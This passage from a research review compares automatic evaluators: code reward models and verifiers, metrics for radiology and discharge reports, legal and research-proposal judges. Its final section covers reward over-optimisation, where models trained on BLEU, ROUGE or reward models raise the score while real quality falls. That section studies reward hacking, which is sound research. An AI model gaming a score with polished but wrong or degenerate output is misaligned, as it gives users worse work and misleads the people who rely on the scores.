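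Themis-RM's lead is only half as large on unfamiliar sources, mostly because both models get nearly everything right on two collections of simple bugs, HumanEvalPack and DebugEval. On the remaining 770 pairs, Themis-RM has a clear advantage that familiar data can't easily explain.

Readability is the exception. Themis-RM-32B judged 90% of pairs correctly on readability commits from its own pipeline, but only 59% on 128 maintainability fixes from another collection, NoFunEval. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points, so 59% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The Skywork model's accuracy also fell, from 77% to 55%, which suggests that the NoFunEval pairs are harder in general. The pipeline's filters may also have made its pairs easier, because language models removed commits without a clear purpose, and a reward model built on a language model will probably do well on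 the commits that remain.

The lowest scores in the benchmark need a different explanation. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that grades in words or digits, ranked 28% of all pairs correctly and 7% of those on memory use, whereas guessing would give 50%. Paul and colleagues don't say how they scored ties, but they blame the coarse scale of such models, so ties almost certainly count as errors. A model that gave both programs the same grade in 86% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 7% if ties counted as errors, but 50% if each tie counted as half right. The comparison is therefore unfair to models with coarse grades, though a model that can't separate two programs is still of little use for choosing between them.

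Ties are a less likely explanation for AceCodeRM-32B's 40% on memory use, because the model outputs a finely graded score. It seems to slightly favour the program that uses more memory.

### Easy bugs and nearly correct programs

Older tests of reward models did not reveal these weaknesses because most of their code pairs came from a few simple collections. In one of these, HumanEvalPack, people planted bugs in solutions to the HumanEval problems and translated them into other programming languages. This collection is now too easy to show which model is better. AceCodeRM-32B gets 98% of its pairs right, compared with 63% on the benchmark as a whole, and even the smallest Skywork model gets 94%.

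Programs that pass most of their tests are much harder to judge. In 37 of the benchmark's pairs, the worse program passes a high proportion of its tests but not all. The Skywork model ranked 14 of these pairs correctly, CodeScaler-8B ranked 16 and Themis-RM-32B ranked 33. With so few pairs, the first two results are consistent with guessing. Developers most need help with nearly correct programs, since an obviously broken program fails the first test.

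Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs in which the correct program had been altered to look worse and the incorrect one to look better. On the Python pairs, accuracy was 58% for Skywork, 75% for CodeScaler-8B and 83% for Themis-RM-32B.

### Choosing one program out of many

Reward models are often used to pick the best of several attempts at a problem. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write 64 programs for each problem on several benchmarks. Choosing at random gave a correct program 36.4% of the time. Choosing with AceCodeRM-7B gave 49.3%, and choosing with the benchmarks' own tests gave 72.3%. The reward model therefore achieved about a third of the possible gain, and about a quarter when the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the programs.

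Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, got better results with verifiers that reason before they answer. Each verifier is given two to five programs for a contest problem and must pick the only one that passes all tests. Guessing would be right 32% of the time. Their best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, was right 80.5% of the time on average, but only 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests.

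They then removed parts of the training method one at a time to see how much each mattered. In the full method, the verifier writes long reasoning, learns from wrong verdicts as well as right ones, and trains on verdicts it produces during training. Replacing the long reasoning with short explanations lowered the 14-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy to 54.3%. Training it on a fixed set of verdicts collected beforehand lowered its accuracy by only 6.7 points and was about five times cheaper. With the fixed set, the accuracy of the smallest verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell below chance, mainly because it gave a readable answer in only 43% of cases.

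In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems. A random choice was correct for 15.6% of the problems, the best verifier's choice for 24.8%, and a choice made by running the real tests for 26.2%. The best verifier therefore found a correct program for about 95% of the problems that had one, compared with 60% for a random choice.

The Themis benchmark predicted these results less well than the older RM-Bench. When two verifiers differed by a statistically significant amount in this test, the Themis benchmark predicted the better one in 78% of cases and RM-Bench in 92%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their verifiers only on contest problems, while the Themis benchmark covers much more than that. A developer should therefore choose a benchmark that resembles the intended task.

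### Learned scores in place of tests during training

Zhu and colleagues also compared reward models with tests as training signals. They trained two language models to write code, each time with a different reward, and measured how often the models' programs passed the tests in four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Passing all tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
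| Skywork-V2 (8B) | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.6% | 43.4% |

Although CodeScaler learned from tests, it did better than they did, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer scale. If eight attempts at a hard problem all fail, the tests give each of them 0 and the model being trained learns nothing, but a reward model can still rank them.

The comparison with the Skywork model isn't entirely fair. A reward model may give a high score to code that looks plausible but can't run, so in CodeScaler's training run Zhu and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to anything that wasn't valid Python. When they added this check and a related adjustment to the Skywork model's training run, its score on one benchmark rose from 23.2% to 27.5%. CodeScaler reached 33.9%, so the two changes explain only part of the gap.

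### Predicting whether a test is any good

Tests need checking too, and this can take longer than checking the program. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict, without running a new test, whether the test works, whether it reaches lines of code that no earlier test did, and whether it catches additional planted faults. Measuring how many planted faults are caught normally means running the tests again for every fault.

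The model's average F-score on Java, Python and Go code was 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best model without special training. On newer projects, most scores were between 0.54 and 0.68.

RM-RF looks more accurate when its predictions are averaged, partly because its errors cancel out. Of the tests GPT-5 wrote, 36% proved useful when run, and RM-RF predicted 33%. For Go, the real figure was 67% and the prediction 41%, while for Java they were 7% and 27%. Someone using it to choose tests for a Java project would keep many useless ones. Its advantage is speed, as a larger version assessed all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

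### When a learned scorer adds something

If good tests exist and the code is easy to run, a reward model adds little to a judgement of correctness. Even a very accurate reward model sometimes ranks a wrong program above a correct one. A reward model trained on pairs only ranks the candidates, so it can't show that all of them are wrong, as a test can. Speed and memory use can also be measured directly, and most reward models judge them badly.

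A learned scorer is more useful when there are no tests. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with a method in which a language model writes eight tests for each problem and runs eight candidate programs on them. The two methods chose about equally good programs, but CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem and the tests took 3.20. A developer with hundreds of candidates could use the reward model to discard most of them and run careful tests on the rest.

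Reward models are also an obvious way to judge code that can't be run, but they are less accurate on the kind of code where this problem arises. The Skywork model got 98% of pairs right on the contest-style bugs in DebugEval and 77% on bug fixes from real projects. For unfinished programs, there may be no suitable scorer. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) used a reward model trained on mathematics to judge code step by step as a model writes it. As of September 2026, a search for an open reward model that could do this for code had found none that met the paper's requirements, which included a suitable licence.

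Reward models could be most useful after the tests, for ranking the programs that pass. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working patches because of their quality, which tests don't measure. Themis-RM is the strongest candidate for this ranking, but it scored 59% on the NoFunEval fixes, which is a reason to try it on a project's own past reviews before relying on it.

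## How do these measures fare in medicine, law and other expert work?

BLEU and ROUGE follow expert judgement only loosely in medicine, partly because the references often contain information the model never received. In law, the best general language model matched checked preference labels on 87% of pairs, and the best reward model matched them on 78%, though the way researchers chose the pairs probably favoured the language models. On research proposals, the best model in an August 2026 test agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

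Nobody can check a radiology report or a defence pleading by running a set of tests, so researchers in these fields have to compare automatic scores with experts' opinions.

### Errors in chest X-ray reports

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray usually has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had board-certified radiologists mark the errors in 624 reports by three AI systems, with three reports for each of 208 examinations. The radiologists noted the kind of each error, such as a missed finding or a wrong location, and whether it mattered clinically.

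Xu and colleagues then correlated each metric's scores with the number of clinically significant errors, using a form of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. A good metric gives higher scores to reports with fewer errors, so its correlation should be negative.

| Metric | What it does | τ, all reports pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | a language model lists the report's errors | −0.183 | −0.246 to −0.122 |
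| SRR-BERT | compares 55 medical labels | −0.133 | −0.193 to −0.071 |
| ROUGE | counts shared words | −0.038 | −0.091 to 0.017 |
| BERTScore | compares vectors | −0.027 | −0.085 to 0.032 |
| BLEU | counts shared n-grams | 0.034 | −0.020 to 0.086 |
| CheXbert | compares 14 medical labels | 0.074 | 0.012 to 0.137 |

The intervals for BLEU and ROUGE include 0, so both may be unrelated to the error counts. CheXbert had a slight tendency to give higher scores to worse reports.

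More than 99% of the pairs in this pooled comparison are reports on different patients, which can hide a metric's ability to compare reports on the same patient. Suppose three reports on one patient contain 0, 1 and 2 errors and have BLEU scores of 10, 8 and 6. Three reports on a second patient contain 3, 4 and 5 errors but score 30, 28 and 26, because that patient's reference uses more stock phrases. BLEU ranks each patient's reports perfectly, but across all six reports, nine of the fifteen pairs are in the wrong order and τ is +0.2 instead of −1.

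When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same examination, BLEU reached −0.153, close to BERTScore (−0.160) and not far behind GREEN (−0.195). ROUGE was not among the top three, but it reached −0.215 on impressions alone. Ignoring ties, −0.153 means BLEU put about 58% of pairs in the right order. That might help a little in choosing between two drafts for the same patient. A hospital deciding which of today's reports need a second look has to compare different patients, so the pooled result is the relevant one for that task.

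BLEU's better result also covers only 89 of the 208 examinations, compared with 188 for BERTScore. An examination drops out if its three reports all have the same score or the same number of errors. BERTScore rarely produces exact ties, so in about a hundred cases BLEU probably gave all three reports the same score, most likely 0. BLEU scores in this field are very low anyway, with six AI systems averaging between 1.9 and 6.4 points out of 100 on the findings sections of one public collection.

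The results also depend on the kind of error. SRR-BERT and CheXbert scores correlated fairly well with the radiologists' counts of missed findings, at about −0.5, because a missing disease usually means a missing label. For invented findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, even the best metrics had no statistically significant correlation with the counts. If a report places fluid around the left lung instead of the right, it differs from the reference by only one word, and the list of diseases stays the same.

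### Dental scans and the meaning of a minus sign

Overlap metrics did much better in a study of dental scans. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts reports on cone-beam CT scans, three-dimensional X-rays of the teeth and jaws. For each scan, radiologists and the clinicians who use such reports ranked the system's draft alongside reports by a novice, an intermediate and a senior radiologist. In a second comparison they ranked six versions, three written by hand and three edited from the system's draft. The clinicians reviewed 100 cases from four dental departments.

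BLEU and ROUGE-L had Spearman correlations of between −0.53 and −0.56 with the clinicians' rankings and between −0.34 and −0.39 with the radiologists' rankings. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative correlation means that a metric tends to give higher scores to the reports people preferred.

Kendall's τ is usually closer to 0 than Spearman's ρ on the same data, so these figures look stronger than they should beside the X-ray results. For normally distributed data, a ρ of −0.55 corresponds to a τ of about −0.38, which is still more than twice as strong as BLEU's correlation on reports about the same X-ray.

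One likely reason is that the dental reports differed more in quality. Wider differences in quality also raised BLEU's correlation on the CoNaLa programming tasks. The novices' reports had an average BLEU score of 0.07 and the senior radiologists' 0.36. The references were also more uniform. They all came from one hospital, the researchers had put them into a standard format, and the system had trained on thousands of reports like them. When everyone describes a healthy jaw joint in the same words, different wording is more likely to mean different content.

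On average, the system's drafts scored higher than reports by intermediate radiologists, who had a year or two of experience after certification, on both BLEU (0.30 against 0.23) and ROUGE-L (0.47 against 0.41). But the radiologists who judged the reports found the drafts less useful clinically, rating them 2.91 against 2.42 on a scale where lower is better. Wu and colleagues suspect that template-like phrasing makes the drafts resemble the references without putting every lesion in the right place.

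The metrics also correlated more strongly with omissions (−0.45 to −0.48) than with incorrect entries (−0.32 to −0.36). Omitting a passage removes many matching words, while writing "tooth 12" instead of "tooth 21" changes a single token.

### References that contain more than the model was given

A radiology reference at least describes the image given to the model. A hospital discharge summary is harder to use as a reference because it covers both what happened in hospital and what should happen next, and the plan for what happens next can include decisions that don't appear in any earlier note.

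Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much of doctors' discharge summaries a model could have drawn from the patients' notes. They took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and had two language models write summaries from each patient's notes. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, split the doctors' and generated summaries into single facts, then checked whether the notes supported each fact and whether a fact in one type of summary also appeared in the other.

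The notes supported only 6,301 of the 33,522 facts (18.8%) in the doctors' summaries. A model that reproduced all the supported facts and invented nothing would still miss more than four fifths of the reference. The notes supported about 65% of the facts in the generated summaries.

Dua and colleagues calculated the overlap between the two summaries separately for supported and unsupported facts. If R is the number of facts in the doctor's summary, G the number in the generated one and M the number they share, then

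overlap = M / (R + G − M)

The two summaries may divide the same content into different numbers of facts, so M is the average of the number of the doctor's facts found in the generated summary and the number of generated facts found in the doctor's summary. For supported facts, the general-purpose model Llama-3.3-70B had counts of 2,091 and 3,240, which makes M 2,665.5. With R at 6,301 and G at 6,814, the overlap is 0.255. For unsupported facts, the average overlap over all admissions was only 0.030.

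The table gives Spearman correlations across admissions to show which of these overlaps ROUGE-L and BLEU reflect. Med42 is a medically specialised model of the same size as Llama.

| Metric and model | Overlap on supported facts | Overlap on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, Llama | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| BLEU, Llama | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, Med42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU, Med42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |

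ROUGE-L scores a summary by its word overlap with the doctor's summary, so it would be a poor measure of how well Llama summarised the notes. Suppose the notes describe a patient's treatment for pneumonia, and the doctor's summary adds an appointment with a lung specialist in two weeks, which the notes don't mention. A model that leaves out the appointment loses points even though it summarised the notes correctly, while a model that guesses "follow-up in two weeks" gains some even though it had no basis for the date.

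This is as much a fault of the reference as of the metric. ROUGE-L compares two texts, and most of the reference is unsupported by the notes. A better comparison method, such as BERTScore, has the same problem if it doesn't use the notes. For Llama, BERTScore also followed the unsupported facts more closely than the supported ones, and for Med42 there was no clear difference. The unsupported content may still be correct, since the doctor may have spoken to the patient, drawn a conclusion from several notes, or used test results that the researchers did not give the models.

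These figures depend on GPT-OSS 120B's judgements. Five clinicians checked a small sample and agreed with 19 of the model's 20 decisions about whether a fact was supported and 19 of 20 about whether facts matched. Dua and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 check a larger sample, and it agreed with 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "unsupported" ones. If Claude's labels were all correct, and GPT-OSS 120B made errors at the same rates on the doctors' facts, the notes really supported about 28% of those facts instead of 18.8%, which would not change the conclusion.

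For 86 admissions, the notes were too long, so the models received only the earliest ones. This doesn't explain the low supported share, because the share was even lower, at 14.3%, for the other 114 admissions, where the models had all the selected notes.

Word overlap and completeness also ranked entries differently in a 2026 clinical summarisation contest. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) lists the two best English entries by BERTScore. The one with the higher ROUGE-1 score (0.44 against 0.38) got 0.83 for completeness from an LLM judge, while the other got 0.94. The judge was a small 9-billion-parameter model that gave nearly every listed entry in every language about 0.70 for fluency, so its scores are weak evidence by themselves. For the same contest's paragraph-length answers to biomedical questions, experts still score precision, recall, repetition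 and readability by hand.

### Trained scorers in an unfamiliar field

A scorer trained on human ratings may work less well on text that differs from its training data, a weakness BLEU doesn't have. In 2022, the organisers of the WMT translation contest described trained metrics as robust to different domains. Zouhar and colleagues tested this claim on biomedical translations in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024).

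The trained metrics' performance fell substantially more on the biomedical text than the overlap metrics' did. It also fell more than the performance of metrics such as BERTScore, which use a pretrained language model but are not trained on translation ratings. Unfamiliar medical vocabulary would probably have affected both the trained metrics and those like BERTScore, so the training on ratings seems not to have carried over to biomedical text.

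A larger fall doesn't necessarily put a trained metric below BLEU, and developers have released new metrics since 2024. But the result is a reason to test a trained metric on the text it will score, even if it did well in a general contest.

### Legal answers

Reward models have the same problem in law, since most of their preference data comes from general conversations. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, ranging from reciting a statute and analysing evidence to predicting a sentence and drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers.

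The table gives the percentage of pairs that six scorers ranked correctly. Knowledge and writing are two of the five categories.

| Scorer | Type | All pairs | Knowledge | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | general model | 86.85 | 91.83 | 82.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 80.54 | 84.15 | 77.42 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | reward model, written verdicts | 78.25 | 78.43 | 75.81 |
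| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model, score only | 78.14 | 77.12 | 72.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | general model | 75.69 | 76.47 | 70.56 |
| LegalOne-8B | language model specialised in law | 74.68 | 83.50 | 54.84 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the best choice for judging legal answers. That is sound advice for someone who can use Claude, but the comparison gives little evidence about whether preference training helps, because the two best reward models have only 8 billion parameters each. Both did better than Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. The test does not show how a reward model as large as the leading general models would do.

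Legal knowledge wasn't enough to do well on writing tasks either. LegalOne-8B had the best knowledge score of the four small models but did little better than guessing on them. The margin of error is about 9 points because there were only 124 writing pairs.

Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal reward models on about 39,000 pairs, most of them from judicial exams, and describe the gains as limited and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B scored 75.69% before this training. Afterwards, a version that outputs only a score reached 72.95%, and one that writes verdicts reached 78.96%. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, the score-only version improved on the original model's 65.78%, reaching 72.58%. Legal preference data can therefore improve a weak judge substantially, but a stronger one may already have learned most of what the data contains.

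### What a reference answer adds

Every task in the legal test has a reference answer, and giving it to the judge usually helped.

| Judge | All pairs, without reference | All pairs, with reference | Writing, without | Writing, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.81 | 82.66 | 85.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54 | 88.73 | 77.42 | 83.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.84 | 86.14 | 75.40 | 78.23 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.65 | 83.43 | 71.77 | 66.53 |
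| GPT-4o | 74.61 | 79.30 | 68.55 | 65.32 |

When given a reference answer, GPT-5.2 improved most as a judge on tasks such as predicting the outcome of a case, where its accuracy rose from 78.89% to 93.92%. These tasks often have one right answer, which a judge with a reference doesn't have to work out. Two of the five judges got worse on writing tasks, perhaps because they marked down good drafts that differed from the reference, as an overlap metric would.

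Part of the gain probably comes from how the benchmark was built. Annotators used the reference answers to write the grading criteria, and those criteria determined which answer counted as better. A judge given the reference therefore has access to much of the information behind the labels. A lawyer with a new case has no reference answer, so the results without a reference better reflect everyday use.

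For the 45 pairs on reciting statutes, Huang and colleagues labelled the answers using their scores on an overlap metric, ROUGE-L, calculated over Chinese characters. This suits the task because someone who asks for the text of Article 22 wants the exact wording, so a paraphrase is a mistake.

### How the choice of pairs can favour language models

For most other tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues paired answers with clearly different scores and had one of five master's students in law check each pair. They kept only the pairs where the student agreed with Gemini's scores.

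This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes cases in which Gemini misjudged a legal question and the student noticed. Other language models may well make the same mistakes. If the filter keeps 80 of 100 candidate pairs, a judge that gets 72 of those right has a published accuracy of 90%. If that judge makes the same mistakes as Gemini and gets only 6 of the 20 discarded pairs right, its accuracy on all 100 is 78%. A small reward model may make different mistakes, in which case its accuracy would fall less if the discarded pairs were included.

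The students were also not fully independent on the writing tasks, where they received Gemini's reasons for its scores because the background material was so long. On these tasks they agreed with the automatic scores on 90% of pairs, the highest share of any category.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is modest. Gemini 3 Flash, a relative of the scoring model, reached 82.95%, behind both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In pairs where a judge had written one of the answers, Huang and colleagues found that none of the models they examined favoured its own answer more than the labels did. Neither result rules out mistakes shared by all large language models. A set of pairs labelled by lawyers alone, without any automatic filter, would settle the question.

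The labels are also less certain than a figure like 86.85% suggests. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, or 84% when ties were excluded. Claude therefore matched the labels slightly more often than the checkers matched each other, on a set from which the filter had already removed the disputed cases.

### Breaking a judgement into criteria

The grading criteria in the legal test form what researchers call a rubric, an explicit list of what a good answer must contain. One exam question concerns a company that hasn't paid a fine of 70,000 yuan, and asks what the authority should do. The rubric has three points:

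- Send a written demand with the amount, the method of payment and the deadline.
- Add 3% of the fine for each day of delay, up to the amount of the fine itself, and inform the company of this.
- If the company neither challenges the decision in time nor complies, ask the local court to enforce it within three months of the end of that period.

The preferred answer gives the 3% rate and the cap but mentions the written demand only briefly. The rejected answer has three numbered steps and describes the demand in more detail, but it gives the surcharge only as "a specified proportion". Neither answer gives the three-month limit. Without the rubric, a reader with no legal training, or a reward model that scores tidy formatting highly, could easily overlook the missing 3% rate and choose the rejected answer.

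*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its developers worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

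An average score can hide a serious failure even when every criterion is sound. If an answer about chest pain misses only "call an ambulance" out of ten equally weighted criteria, it scores 90%. The experts who write a rubric therefore also have to decide how much each criterion is worth, or which failures should make the whole answer fail.

Rubrics also turn one broad question into several narrow ones, which language models seem better able to answer. In Dua and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed with GPT-OSS 120B on 38 of 40 decisions about whether a text contained a given fact. But when a model compared whole summaries by Llama and Med42, the winner depended on the criterion. Llama won on avoiding unsupported additions (135 admissions to 61), and Med42 won on leaving out fewer supported facts (98 to 48). On overall clinical quality, Med42 won 86, Llama won 77, and 37 were ties. An overall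 verdict depends on how much each fault matters, which a clinician needs to judge.

Who writes the rubric may also matter. Huang and colleagues asked several model judges to write their own rubric for each question before choosing an answer. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell slightly, from 86.85% to 85.99%, GPT-4o's rose from 74.61% to 75.88%, and Kimi-K2.5's dropped from 80.65% to 71.83%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models wrote generic criteria such as clarity and completeness, where a legal expert would have asked for the 3% rate. They didn't test the judges with the experts' own rubrics, so the benefit of expertise remains a plausible guess.

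### Research proposals, where experts disagree

No one can write down the correct research proposal in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5.

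At first, when two researchers compared proposals written for the same question, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, which revealed both differences of opinion and misreadings, and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgement, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

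For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater. The two scores in a pair often came from different people, one of whom may have been stricter. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

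The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest, and nearly all the results were compatible with guessing. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is less likely to be due to chance, though both figures are uncertain.

The legal test dropped pairs on which a language model disagreed with the experts, but this one kept them. That may explain part of the difference between 87% on the legal test and 60% on this one, but the tasks are too different to tell how much.

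Two weaknesses account for some of the models' errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18, which looks like a consistent bias that might be fairly easy to correct.

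Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of multi-step tasks, but both scored near chance on the proposals. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on proposals written for different questions.

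## What happens when a model is trained to raise its score?

Training a model to raise a score often improves its outputs at first and then makes them worse, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It affects both overlap metrics and reward models, and a metric or reward model's high accuracy on a benchmark does little to prevent it. In an October 2026 experiment on story writing, models trained with the more accurate kind of judge usually wrote worse stories than those trained with the less accurate kind.

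### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to a programming question, each with a real quality and a reward model score out of 10.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Polished but wrong | 1% | 2 | 10 |

The reward model makes only one kind of mistake, which affects one answer in a hundred. Given two random answers of different quality, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time.

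Suppose a developer has the model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If even one answer is polished but wrong, the developer will keep a wrong answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being polished but wrong, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Average score of the chosen answer | Average real quality | Chance that it is the wrong kind |
|---|---|---|---|
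| 1 | 5.65 | 5.57 | 1% |
| 4 | 6.91 | 6.60 | 4% |
| 11 | 7.98 | 7.15 | 10% |
| 64 | 8.95 | 5.15 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.85 | 2.46 | 92% |

Searching through more answers mostly finds more good ones up to about 11 answers, but beyond that it mostly finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. When the reward model chooses from 64 answers, its choice is on average worse than an answer picked at random.

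Purely random error would do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals real quality plus independent error. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in real quality, so quality never falls as the score rises. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as can happen when a reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

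### Models trained on BLEU and ROUGE

Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on the model itself, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an attempt to improve English-to-French translation this way, with BLEU as the reward. The BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. The raters scored only 500 sentences, so they could have missed a small improvement. Google still left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, because it doubted that the step improved anything except BLEU.

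ROUGE did visible damage. For *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), people rated summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Raising ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One summary from the model trained only on ROUGE-L ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained model's more readable version scored 41.6. Stray words like these can still match words in the reference.

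Developers can cause the same problem without reinforcement learning by keeping whichever design scores best. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a translation system tuned on ordinary BLEU scored 45.0 on that metric. A second system, tuned on BLEU with paraphrased references, scored 39.8 on ordinary BLEU, but people rated its translations higher.

Learned scores worked better as rewards than word-overlap metrics in some of these early tests. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced ROUGE-L with a learned reward, and the number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two in a sample of 20 articles. Human ratings also rose.

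### How quality rises and falls

Tracking quality throughout training takes more ratings than people can easily provide. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's outputs against one of the small reward models and used the gold model to check whether the outputs had improved.

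They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new outputs, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. For choosing the best of n outputs, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score follows

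- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects how quickly quality improves and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop. For best-of-n, this is d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning it is d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, reinforcement learning should stop at d = 2.7, for a gain of 1.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.8.

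Larger reward models had this effect. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

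The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. However, they treated the gold model's labels as correct by definition. If real labellers prefer a friendly wrong answer, training on their labels does further harm that these curves don't measure.

### Later versions of the curve

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. A correction for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

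Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence a developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

So either the data or the permitted distance sets the limit, and increasing the other does not help. Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. A curve based on √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

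The formula implies diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons should add about 11% less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. It also suggests optimising further when more comparisons are available. Since K grows with ln n in best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many outputs. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula only by selecting or reweighting existing outputs, so it may not apply exactly to a model that changes during training.

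### Accurate judges can be poor teachers

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 outputs on seven sets of tasks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the benchmark was much less informative. It could identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they had started from a different model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

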